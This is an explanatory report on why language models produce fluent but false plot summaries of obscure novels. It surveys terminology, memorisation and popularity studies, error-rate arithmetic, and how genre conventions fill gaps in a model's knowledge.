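# How language models invent plots and characters for fiction they barely know

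## What confabulation about a book is

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give fluent but wrong plot summaries of books that few people have written about. In *What I discovered from ChatGPT* (2026), the novelist Craig Brown describes getting a summary of his own *A Little Something to Hide*, a novel in vignettes about the passengers on a coach from San Francisco to Albuquerque, and says of the events in the summary, "None of that happened."

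A confabulation is a false statement that a model produces fluently and presents as fact, filling a gap in what it knows. The term doesn't imply that the model means to deceive. Most people call this error a hallucination, but confabulation is the more exact word. Direct evidence about little-known fiction is limited, and comes mostly from reports like Brown's, by people who happened to know the book. These reports prove that the error occurs, but not how often. The experiments behind researchers' definitions instead used factual questions on subjects such as medicine and general knowledge.

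### From a title to a plot

A language model produces any text, including a plot summary, one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit a very large body of human writing.

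A model's weights mostly store patterns from its training text rather than copies of it. *Bad Readers*, a 2024 essay in The New York Review of Books, borrows the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's comparison to a compressed photograph, which takes up less space but has blurrier detail. When given a title and an author's name, the model therefore draws both on what it learned about that work and on what it learned about similar works. Its sentences read equally well before and after its knowledge of that particular work runs out, so the prose doesn't show where that happens.

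In the essay's example, its author had posted a line about an "artificial nanny app" from Richard Powers's novel *Playground*, and a reader reported that ChatGPT credited it to *The Circle* by Dave Eggers. When the author tried it himself, ChatGPT named Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot*, and Google's Gemini gave *The Expanse* as a likely source. All three are real fiction in which such a line could plausibly appear. A day later ChatGPT replied that it could not find the quotation, so even in 2024 the wrong answer was not inevitable. The same procedure also produces correct plots for famous novels, so the essay's conclusion that such models have no knowledge at all is too strong to be useful here. In this report, "knowledge from training" means what a model can state from its weights alone, with no text supplied and no search.

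Sometimes an invented plot visibly comes from the book's title. A teacher's blog post, *summary judgment*, records Gemini's summary of Dorothy L. Sayers's *The Nine Tailors*. In the summary, a vicar dies and somebody discovers a bell "with nine tails". In the novel, the tailors are strokes of a church bell, rung for a dead man. Plenty of people have written about the novel, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the error.

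### With the text and without it

Brown's title-only summary shows what can go wrong when a model has only a work's title and author. The risk is greatest with an obscure work, meaning one with little text about it online, whatever its quality or sales.

Confabulating about a book is different from making mistakes when summarising a supplied text. Amazon, for example, withdrew an AI-made recap of its series *Fallout* which, as Gizmodo reported, placed flashbacks from 2077 in the 1950s. In that case, the model had the material but misrepresented it.

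Many chatbots can also use retrieval, which means looking up text on the web or in a library and giving it to the model before it answers. This helps only if the search finds something relevant and true. In *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) repeated a search that a journalist had complained about and got a similar answer. Google's AI Overview, the summary above the ordinary results, gave a release date and a plot for a nonexistent sequel to Disney's *Encanto*.

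These situations can look alike to a user. In 2024 Nilay Patel, an editor at The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. The site blocked ChatGPT's browser, as Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, and the model invented the contents. Patel had good reason to think he had supplied the text, but ChatGPT never received it. A citation is also weak evidence that the model has the text. When Busby, in *A brief addendum to the recent post on The Magpie*, questioned ChatGPT about that novel, it referred to Faded Page, an online library of old books, but invented dialogue and a quotation from a nonexistent Chapter XIII.

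Only part of Brown's own case is clearly confabulation. ChatGPT's first outline, which had no spoilers, matched almost word for word what he had been reading in unsolicited marketing emails, which recycled his reviews. The outline may have come from a search or from training, and he does not record which. Only the spoilers, which reviewers tend to leave out, were pure invention. Such cases should be classified by the text that reached the model, regardless of what the user believed or the answer cited.

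### The word and its neighbours

Hallucination is a broader term than confabulation. Writers apply it to invented citations, misreported documents, contradictions and slips of logic, and researchers have not agreed on its limits. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that only 35% of 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five leading conferences, defined it as a confident or plausible error. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) objects to the metaphor because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing, a point it takes from *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) by Smith, Greaves and Panch. The New York Review essay objects to the word because it makes the error sound like an occasional malfunction in a machine that otherwise reports facts. The essay argues that one process produces both true and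 false sentences, which fits how a model produces a title-only summary.

Lying requires believing a statement is false and wanting someone else to believe it. A wrong plot is not evidence of either. When Brown asked ChatGPT whether it was fibbing, it said it was, but this is very weak evidence of lying because the question invited a yes, and the same reply said ChatGPT had no reliable evidence that the novel existed, though Brown had published it. ChatGPT also explained that it had generated the plot from the title and the author's name. That is plausible, but the explanation is also generated text, not a record of what happened inside the model.

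In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater propose the word "bullshit" instead, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Isadora, in *Merit, Manners and ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh course blog, quotes their claim that the models' goal is "to provide a normal-seeming response to a prompt". Isadora prefers their word partly because "hallucination" implies human-like cognition, though having a goal or being indifferent to truth is about as human. The larger problem is that a correct summary also counts as bullshit on this view, because the model produced it in the same way. That may be a fair criticism of chatbots, but it doesn't help someone who needs to tell the right summaries from the wrong ones.

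The term "confabulation" comes from medicine. Some people whose memory has been damaged, for instance by a burst aneurysm or by Korsakoff's syndrome (a brain disorder common among heavy drinkers), give false accounts of their own past and believe them. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) cites an old description of this as "honest lying". Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulation from provoked confabulation, which is prompted by a question. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses provoked confabulation to create test data, by having a person answer a question they don't know the answer to. One such answer, about an American retirement account, uses the proper financial vocabulary but invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals. A language model does much the same when it gives a book a wrong plot that fits its genre.

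*Confabulation* (2024) makes the case for borrowing the word "confabulation", which does not suggest that a model has senses, is gentler on people with psychiatric illnesses, and does not imply malice. The word also suits books because a model seems to fill gaps in what it knows about them with something plausible.

*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, however, argues that models resemble these patients only in behaviour. A patient has lost or muddled memories of their own life, whereas a model has no such memories and may never have had any information about an obscure novel. Patients also tend to hold to their stories when challenged, but ChatGPT dropped Brown's plot as soon as it was politely questioned. Using a clinical term can also lead people to claim more than the evidence supports. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* moves from describing honest lying in patients to suggesting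 that models "may honestly believe" in a section of the prompt that is not there, but a wrong answer is not evidence of such a belief.

Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of the researchers preferred the term "fabrication", although many people take that word to imply intent. "Confabulation" seems the better term as long as it is used only to describe the output, without implying a mind behind it.

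### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use the word more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), reserving it for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, the number used to start the random choice of tokens. In their example, a model given identical instructions and asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because its training text contained them, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

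The restriction is useful in practice because a program can detect answers that vary by asking the same question repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on trivia, biology, arithmetic problems and short biographies, using older models such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4. They say it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

That exception matters a lot for fiction. Suppose a model has no information about a particular country-house mystery, and one type of culprit is far more common than any other in the mysteries it did learn from. It may then name that type every time. The answer is fluent and false, and it fills in for missing knowledge. But because it is stable, it is not confabulation under the *Nature* definition, even though a student who repeats it in an essay is just as wrong.

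Kim and colleagues define confabulation in nearly the opposite way, though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several forms of instruction and five randomness settings. If the first answer is wrong but any variant produces the right one, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model had the knowledge. They call it a confabulation only when every variant fails and the model never expresses uncertainty. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. They caution that another rewording can always turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so their count of confabulations is an upper limit on what the model cannot reach.

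A model asked how a novel ends might give a different wrong ending each time, and both papers would count that as confabulation. If it gives the same wrong ending however the question is worded, only Kim and colleagues would count it. Only Farquhar and colleagues would count the errors of a model that sometimes gets the ending right, as with sotorasib. Two published "confabulation rates" may therefore count mostly different errors. The wide definition includes all three patterns because they are equally harmful to a reader who wants to know the plot. It excludes guesses that the model labels as guesses.

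### Four hard cases

A model asked about a book may summarise its film adaptation instead. In Stephen King's *The Shining*, the hotel's boiler explodes, while in Stanley Kubrick's film, Jack Torrance freezes to death in a maze. A summary of the novel that ends in the maze is wrong, even though it contains no invention and would seem correct to someone who had seen only the film. Whether this error is confabulation depends on what else the model can state. If it gives the right ending when asked how the book and film differ, it had the information but mixed up the two works, which is the sort of error that Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion. If it can't, it has confabulated by using the film to fill a gap in its information about the novel.

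Interpretations are harder to judge. A critic could argue for or against the claim that the old poet in Roberto Bolaño's *The Savage Detectives* stands for a defeated generation. A model that states this as settled fact is overconfident but not false, so the claim falls outside the definition. An interpretation that rests on an event the author never wrote can't be defended in this way. Summaries mix interpretations with factual claims. *The Savage Detectives VI*, a reader's account of discussing the novel with ChatGPT, quotes a single sentence in which three young men visit the poet "early in the novel". One of the three does not go, which is a factual error. "Early" is only misleading, because the visit probably takes place during the weeks that Part I covers, but its narration runs through Part II and does not finish until page 588.

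A summary of a book that does not exist is confabulation even though there is no text for it to contradict, because it presents the book as real and its invented plot as fact. Isadora made up a title, "Merit and Manners", and asked ChatGPT for a short academic analysis of it as an early story by Jane Austen. ChatGPT supplied one, along with passages it claimed to be reproducing from the public domain, but Isadora could not find them anywhere else. In that case the user introduced the falsehood, but it can also come from the model. A freelance writer used AI to produce a summer reading list for the *Chicago Sun-Times*, and Gizmodo notes that ten of its 15 books did not exist.

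An invented plot is confabulation when the model attributes it to a book that somebody else wrote. If the user asked for a new story, the same text is fiction, word for word. Brown told his readers they were welcome to use ChatGPT's plot for a novel, and Busby thought the invented dialogue was passable pulp. If either of them had asked for a new story, there would have been nothing to correct. Some requests are ambiguous, such as "tell me the story of" followed by a title that the model cannot place. If the answer begins with a statement that the story is made up, it is still fiction. Otherwise the user will normally take it for a report of an existing book, and it has to be judged as one.

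## How knowledge of a work depends on how much is written about it

A language model may barely know a novel because the training data contained hardly any text about it, or because the text was there but left little trace in the weights. The difference affects which parts of a summary are likely to be right. If the training data included a scan of a 1987 detective novel that sold a few thousand copies, the model has processed every scene, but perhaps only once, and it usually retains far less from one copy than from hundreds. If the training data held only three newspaper reviews, the model may give the right detective and the right victim but invent the murderer, because reviewers rarely reveal that. A library catalogue entry alone would supply an author, a year and perhaps the heading "detective fiction", which is enough to begin a summary but not to describe the plot. If no text mentioned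 the novel, the model has only the words of the title and what it learned from other books.

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these happened, because most companies that make chatbots don't publish their training data. So researchers test what a model can state and compare the results with the number of people who copy, read or look up a work. Nearly all of this research uses well-known books or short factual questions, so it is better evidence of the general pattern than of what models know about the plots of little-known novels.

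### The missing-name test

The name cloze is a memory test in which a model must supply the one character name removed from a short passage. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Cramer and colleagues ran it on 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. They used 100 passages from each work, each 40 to 60 tokens long and containing one person's name and no other names. They told the model that it had seen the passage in training and had to guess even if unsure.

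In one passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family go to the farm with baskets of seed-yams after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing name, "Okonkwo". The passages contain almost no clues to the names. One of the researchers scored 0% on the test without looking anything up, and always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have scored 0.6%. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised some of the book's wording.

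These results are dated, since they come from the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% of those from the first *Harry Potter* and 57% of those from *1984*. Its accuracy on most books was much lower. It averaged 24.4% on classics from before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 2.0% on Global Anglophone fiction (English-language novels from outside the United States and Britain) and 1.7% on novels by Black authors.

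Those last two figures are partly evidence of neglect, but GPT-4 also averaged only 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.6% on Pulitzer Prize nominees. It did much better on the old classics and science fiction than on almost everything else from the past century. A model can have memorised very little of the text of a novel that most well-read people would recognise.

A model with a low score may still be able to summarise the book, because the name cloze tests exact wording. A model that had learned from dozens of study guides but never from the novel would fail most of the passages and might still get the plot right. A model could also complete a much-quoted line without being able to say how the book ends.

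### Copies, quotations and popularity

To see why GPT-4 had memorised some books better than others, Chang and colleagues took ten strings of ten words from each book and searched for exact matches on Google, Bing and two large collections of training text. They then used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, to check whether the books with the most matches also had the highest name cloze scores. The correlation with Google results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Correlations with the other sources ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 for the older books and from 0.21 to 0.41 for the later ones.

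The figure for later books is weaker partly because few copies of them are on the open web. A typical string from *Alice* had 2,590 Google results, but one from *A Game of Thrones* had 41, even though that novel was among the 20 in-copyright books that GPT-4 had memorised best. Much of the copyrighted text that the searches found was in short pieces, some on Goodreads, where readers rate and quote books, and some on study sites such as Course Hero and LitCharts. A novel that teachers assign is therefore more likely to be quoted in the training data, even if no full copy is included.

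The researchers suspect that a book's popularity explains both its web copies and its memorisation, and they don't claim that the copies cause the memorisation. *Moby-Dick*, for instance, is widely read, so it has many library copies, many quotations in journals that search engines don't index, and probably several copies in the training data. Exact ten-word matches are also a limited measure for obscure fiction, because they count copies and quotations of a book but not discussion of it. A novel about which critics had written 50 essays, all in their own words, would produce almost no matches. So *Speak, Memory* supports the idea that models know more about works with more text online, but it didn't measure how much people had written about each work.

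### Getting a model to recite a book

Later researchers have tried to extract whole stretches of text. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used 32 English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, 500 tokens of a book at a time and compared the next 30 tokens it produced with the original. The correlation between a book's similarity score and its number of Goodreads ratings was 0.5. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, *Alice* scored 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76. The highest score was 0.95, for *The Communist Manifesto*, which is not fiction.

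The number of ratings a book had did not always predict how much of it the model could reproduce. Five of the books joined Project Gutenberg only after Meta had finished collecting its training data, and the model could reproduce very little of any of them, including one with roughly a thousand ratings. This suggests that having many readers doesn't help much if the text is missing from the training data, although this is only one book. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* had just 344 ratings, but the model reproduced a good deal of it, perhaps because religious websites copy it freely. The model did as badly on two other old books, *Rosin the Beau* with two ratings and *Science and Medieval Thought* with none, as on the five late additions. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether these two were in the training data but too rare for the model to memorize, or were missing from it, and the same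 uncertainty applies to almost any obscure novel.

They also found that the chat-tuned model reproduced almost nothing from any of nine books, but that further training on 500 passages from other books restored most of the text the untuned version could reproduce. The chat tuning had mostly changed how the model responded and left the memorised text in place. A chatbot's failure to quote a novel is therefore weak evidence that its weights contain nothing about the book.

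More recent work suggests that models memorise at least some famous books more thoroughly than researchers had assumed. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the whole of the first *Harry Potter* book can be reproduced from Llama 3.1 70B. But fame alone doesn't determine how much of a book a model will reproduce. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 95% of *1984* but only 2% of *Beloved* and about 0.1% of *Catch-22*.

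In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested how well models summarize books from memory, though only on 25 classics such as *Dracula* and *Anna Karenina*. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, wrote five summaries of each book from the title and author alone and five from the full text. The same two models then compared the summaries in pairs. On average, the summaries written from the full text won. For a few books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the title-only summaries often won, possibly because the models lost track of details in the middle of a very long text.

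That result is impressive for knowledge from training, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers asked the judging models which summary was more complete and whether either lacked events or characters found in the other, so an invented duel could have helped a summary. The researchers also read samples for four of the books and generally agreed with the models' judgments, which makes large-scale invention unlikely for classics. The same scoring method would be much riskier for an obscure novel, because a model can easily make an invented plot look complete.

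### From weak memory to wrong answers

*Speak, Memory* includes one test of GPT-4's errors on fiction it barely knew. Chang and colleagues gave the model a 250-word passage from each book and asked for the year the book first appeared. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of the books with the highest name cloze scores, and by 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. GPT-4 named a year every time. An error of 14.5 years is fairly small for a guess, because vocabulary and technology help to date a passage, but they don't give similar clues to how a plot ends.

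The clearest figures on popularity and error come from outside fiction. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", from facts in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They had LLaMA-3-8B, a small 2024 model, complete about 12,000 of them, and sorted the subjects into three bands by monthly Wikipedia page views. The model correctly completed 5% of the sentences about subjects in the lowest band and 52% in the highest.

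They also separated two types of wrong answer. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago has used an association it learned from training text that often mentions the two together. A model that says the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has probably learned nothing about her, and would have given a similar answer for another name. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the connections through which the subject's name influences the answer and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they classed the error as based on an association with the subject.

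In the lowest band, 94% of all responses were errors unconnected to the subject and 1% were errors built on associations. In the highest band, the figures were 34% and 14%. As a work becomes better known, wrong answers should therefore become rarer but more closely tied to the work. For example, a summary of *The Shining* that ends in the film's maze contains an error of association, whereas a stock ending attached to an unknown thriller is unconnected to the work. This extrapolates from single facts to plots. The study also had no category for abstention (a model saying it does not know instead of answering), so a chatbot that is free to decline would not necessarily give false answers about 95% of obscure subjects.

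### A famous work and a rare fact

A work can be famous while a particular fact about it is rarely mentioned. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tried to separate the two. They asked six models, all released before 2025, who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. For each question, they counted how many language editions of Wikipedia covered the subject, how many covered the right answer, and how many articles in a copy of Wikipedia mentioned both. They then measured how well each count predicted a correct answer with the other two held constant.

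The number of articles that mentioned both the subject and the answer was the best predictor overall. For songs, this was true of all six models. For films, the film's fame predicted correct answers about as well, and slightly better for two of the models. For basketball players, two of the weaker models did best when the birthplace was a famous city, presumably because few Wikipedia articles mention both a given player and the town. None of these correlations was above 0.4, so they leave a lot unexplained, and Ni and colleagues say their results show association, not cause.

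They also compared facts with the same number of joint mentions. Models did better when the fact was one of the main ones in Wikipedia's coverage of the subject, as a film's director usually is. The fate of a minor character is much less central. If the pattern holds for fiction, a model's chance of naming a novel's murderer correctly depends mainly on how many texts mention the novel and the murderer together. Spoiler-free reviews don't add to that number, even if there are hundreds of them.

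Wrong answers were better known than right ones for birthplaces, as the paper's title suggests, but not for film directors. When ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace, the typical wrong city had pages in 186 language editions of Wikipedia and the typical right one in 75. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, so it was repeatedly naming the same big cities. When it gave the wrong director, the typical wrong name had pages in 5 language editions and the typical right one in 21, and most of the wrong names were distinct. Models may therefore repeat a few stock answers for some questions and give many different ones for others.

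The strongest evidence against the idea that models invent more about rare subjects comes from medicine. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on assigning codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts, to phrases in hospital notes. When the researchers marked the phrases for them, the models gave nonexistent codes 14% to 19% of the time. There was almost no correlation (−0.0386) between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it.

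This result may not carry over to novels. The researchers counted how often concepts occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and doctors may write about a common complaint every day without its code ever appearing on the web. They also used a correlation that measures straight-line relationships, which can miss a curved one when a few concepts are very common and most are rare. They work for a company that sells a competing system, although that has no obvious bearing on this figure. Still, a medical code resembles a minor character's name in that both are arbitrary details that a model can't work out from the rest of what it knows, however familiar the subject is.

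### Stronger models and half-known subjects

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, built popularity into the scoring of a test. They picked subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, about 200 words long, that had to include three particular facts. This is nearer to a plot summary than a one-word quiz answer is. They estimated each subject's popularity from seven statistics, including page views, the length of its Wikipedia page and the number of references, and they estimated how hard the three facts were from how often models had got similar ones right. The difficulty of a question was then

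difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − P)))

where C is the average difficulty of the three facts, P is the subject's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the result changes. Hard facts about unpopular subjects push the value towards 1, and easy facts about popular ones push it towards 0. The final score multiplies a model's accuracy by the difficulty of the questions it received, divided by the average difficulty, so that a model doesn't benefit from an easy draw. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, came first with 65.6%. Stronger models have appeared since.

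The most relevant result for fiction is that stronger models usually identified the subject correctly but still made mistakes about it. Small models wrote an overview that didn't fit the subject in about 55% of the answers they attempted, compared with about 12% for the larger commercial models. In the overviews that did fit, the share of requested facts that were wrong or missing fell much less, from about half for the small models to between a quarter and a third for the larger ones. For a novel, that would mean giving the right author, premise and setting but saying that the wrong brother inherits the house.

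Two features of the method limit what it can show about obscure works. Robertson and colleagues skipped any subject missing any of the seven statistics, which must have removed many of the least documented ones. The weighting also gives each model one overall score rather than separate error rates for famous and obscure subjects.

### Ways of measuring obscurity

Most fiction is obscure. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted about 7.5 million titles from IMDb, the film and television database, by the number of votes they had received, and found that 767 of them accounted for a third of all votes. A test of only famous films or books therefore covers almost none of what exists, and any study of the rest needs some way to rank it.

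Wikipedia page views are easy to get, but they measure attention to a work rather than how much is written about it. When a streaming service adapts a novel, thousands of people may look up the book in a week, even if nobody writes anything new about it. Many little-known novels have no Wikipedia page, so page views can't distinguish one of these with 30 long reviews from one with none.

Reader ratings cover far more books, but a rating adds no text from which a model could learn the plot. A book with few ratings may also have been copied widely in places where nobody rates it, as *The First Book of Adam and Eve* was.

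Searching for exact phrases from a work finds copies and quotations. Searching for its title also finds discussion, but if another work has the same title, the results include both. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. Anyone counting hits for "Choke" could also confuse the two novels and conclude that Woods's book was well documented.

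Fan wikis make popularity figures especially unreliable for games, television series and long fantasy cycles. Volunteers retell the plot episode by episode and write a page for each character, which is the information a summary needs. A game could have hundreds of these pages but few ratings or reviews, so it would look obscure by most of the other measures. None of the ten websites where *Speak, Memory* found the most copyrighted text was a fan wiki, but that search looked for exact wording, and wikis mostly paraphrase. It is unclear how much wikis improve a model's summaries. For a single work, counting the separate texts that retell its plot is probably better than relying on any of these popularity figures.

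All these measures are less reliable for fiction in languages other than English. A Hungarian novel may have few reviews in English and many in Hungarian, so an English search would make it look more obscure than it is. Counting the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on a work favours works with an international audience over works that are famous in one country. Robertson and colleagues warn that Wikidata under-represents subjects from outside the English-speaking world.

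The research on books has the same gap. Chang and colleagues tested only fiction in English and left other languages to later work, and the 32 books in the extraction study were also in English. Twelve of the 25 classics in the summary experiment were first written in another language, but Fu and colleagues used English translations, and works such as *Don Quixote* and *Madame Bovary* are well known in English. These results don't show how well a model knows a novel that is famous only in its own language, or whether it would do better if asked in that language.

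### Why a half-known work can come out worst

It seems natural to expect the most false summaries for the least known works. That isn't necessarily true, because a model can decline to answer. The rate of false answers is the share of questions that the model answers, multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong:

false answers = share answered × share of answers that are wrong

The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions about a famous novel and gets 5% of those answers wrong, so it gives false answers to 4.9% of all the questions. It answers 85% of questions about a half-known novel, because it recognises the title and author, but 60% of those answers are wrong, so it gives false answers to 51% of the questions. It answers only 20% of questions about an unknown novel, so although 95% of those answers are wrong, it gives false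 answers to only 19% of the questions.

The result depends heavily on how often the model declines to answer. If it answered more than about 54% of the questions about the unknown novel, that novel would again have the highest rate of false answers. In Robertson and colleagues' test, even models of similar strength differed widely in how often they declined.

The formula also describes the risk to somebody who is about to ask a question. For somebody who already has an answer, only the share of answers that are wrong matters, and in the example it rises from 5% to 60% to 95%. A model is less likely to summarize an unknown novel, but the summaries it does give of such novels are the least trustworthy.

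Sun and colleagues provide the closest real data, although the data are from 2023 and cover catalogue facts, such as who wrote a book, rather than plots. They told the models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident, and divided books and films into three bands of popularity, each with a third of the total popularity. The table multiplies the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were wrong, both calculated from their published figures.

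| Model and subject | Most popular | Middle | Least popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, films | 74% × 20% = 15% | 72% × 24% = 17% | 26% × 57% = 15% |
| GPT-4, books | 47% × 52% = 24% | 46% × 47% = 22% | 29% × 42% = 12% |
| Llama 2 70B, films | 67% × 42% = 28% | 64% × 47% = 30% | 56% × 81% = 45% |
| Llama 2 70B, books | 67% × 78% = 52% | 67% × 81% = 54% | 60% × 95% = 57% |

Only GPT-4's results for films peak in the middle, and the peak is small. With about 1,000 questions in each band, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The table does confirm that a model can make up for knowing less by declining to answer. GPT-4's answers about the least popular films were wrong nearly three times as often as its answers about the most popular ones, but it answered so few of the questions about them that its rate of false answers across all questions was the same for both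 groups. Llama 2 kept answering most of the time, and its rate of false answers was highest for the least popular books and films.

GPT-4's results for books are odder, because even among the questions it answered, it was right more often about the least popular books. The book questions came from only four templates and were not limited to fiction, so this result may be due more to the questions than to how GPT-4 handles obscure books in general.

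A plot summary is harder to get entirely right than the answer to a short question because it makes many claims. If a summary makes 20 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 36%. Real claims aren't independent, since a model that gets the murderer wrong will probably get the motive wrong too. Still, the share of summaries counted as wrong depends on whether one false event is enough to fail a summary. In Robertson and colleagues' test, about 40% of the stronger models' responses had exactly one of the three requested facts wrong.

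If a model recognises many titles and declines to answer about those it doesn't, it is reasonable to predict that it will invent the most about half-known fiction. Neither the catalogue questions in *Head-to-Tail* nor the tests on famous classics confirm this. Confirming it would require asking models for the plots of novels at every level of obscurity, counting the refusals, and checking the summaries against the books.

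## Plots pieced together from genre conventions

When a model does answer a question about a novel it barely knows, the plot it gives is usually conventional for the genre. For example, a little-known detective novel might have a retired botanist work out from pollen on a coat that a schoolteacher drowned in a greenhouse tank, not in the river. A model that has only the title and author might describe a gloomy police inspector who arrives in a village, uncovers an old family secret, loses a witness to a second murder and unmasks the local doctor. None of these elements appear in the novel, though many detective novels contain at least one of them.

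A plot pieced together from genre conventions consists of the events, settings and character types that people most expect in that genre. Few or none of these appear in the actual book. The error is hard to spot for someone who hasn't read the book, because each detail is plausible for the genre.

The plot as a whole may still be too typical. Suppose that about half the novels in a genre make the most common choice on each of ten points, such as the detective's job and the murderer's motive, and that the choices are independent. Only about one novel in a thousand then makes the most common choice on all ten. A model that fills every gap with the most common choice will always describe a completely conventional plot, even though few novels in the genre have one.

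Most evidence on how this happens comes from summaries of famous books and from short factual questions, so applying it to obscure fiction takes some inference.

### Memory of the book and knowledge of the genre

A simple formula helps to explain why a default sometimes beats the truth. It is a deliberate simplification, not a description of the calculations inside a language model. It treats the probability that a model will give a particular detail as a weighted average:

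P(detail) = w × P(detail in this work) + (1 − w) × P(detail in similar works)

Here w is the strength of the model's specific memory of the work, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose that for the detective's occupation in the botanist novel, this memory gives "botanist" a probability of 0.95 and "policeman" 0.01, while similar works give them 0.001 and 0.20.

| Strength of memory | Botanist | Policeman |
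|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.86 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.03 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20 ≈ 0.18 |

With these numbers, the policeman becomes more likely than the botanist once w falls below about 0.17. Memory has to be quite weak before that happens, because the genre's probability is spread over many occupations. Even at w = 0.1, about 72% of the probability goes to other occupations, such as journalist, priest and private investigator. Repeated questions will then produce several different wrong detectives if the software picks at random according to these probabilities, or the same policeman each time if it always picks the most likely one.

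The value of w can also vary between details of the same book. Since reviewers rarely reveal the murderer, a model could have w = 0.9 for the detective and close to 0 for the solution. Its summary would then start with the real premise and end with a stock solution.

A model can also be right by luck. If the detective really were a policeman, "policeman" would be the most likely answer even at w = 0. Correct but conventional details are therefore weak evidence that a model knows a book. A correct detail that is unusual for the genre, such as the botanist, would be much better evidence.

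The formula's biggest omission is how details affect each other. In a language model, each token depends on the ones before it. Once the word "Inspector" is in the summary, a sergeant, a police station and an impatient superior all become more likely. One wrong default therefore makes others more likely, and the resulting plot is coherent. A correct detail can also lead to wrong ones. After mentioning the botanist, the model may well add a rare orchid and a plant poison, which suit fictional botanists in general, and never mention the pollen.

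### Titles, cover copy and the author's other books

The formula doesn't specify which works count as similar. In practice, that depends largely on the wording of the question, starting with the title. A title can supply an object, as with Gemini's bell "with nine tails", but more often a word in it suggests a genre. "Inspector" would suggest a police novel, and "Orchid" a novel about botanists or a romance set in the tropics.

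A title can also lead a model to one particular famous work. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from outside fiction. When asked who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. The rest of the title should have ruled Kaplan out, but the familiar phrase apparently had more influence on the answer. This is a single case about an academic paper, but a model could make the same mistake with a forgotten novel whose title shares a phrase with a bestseller's.

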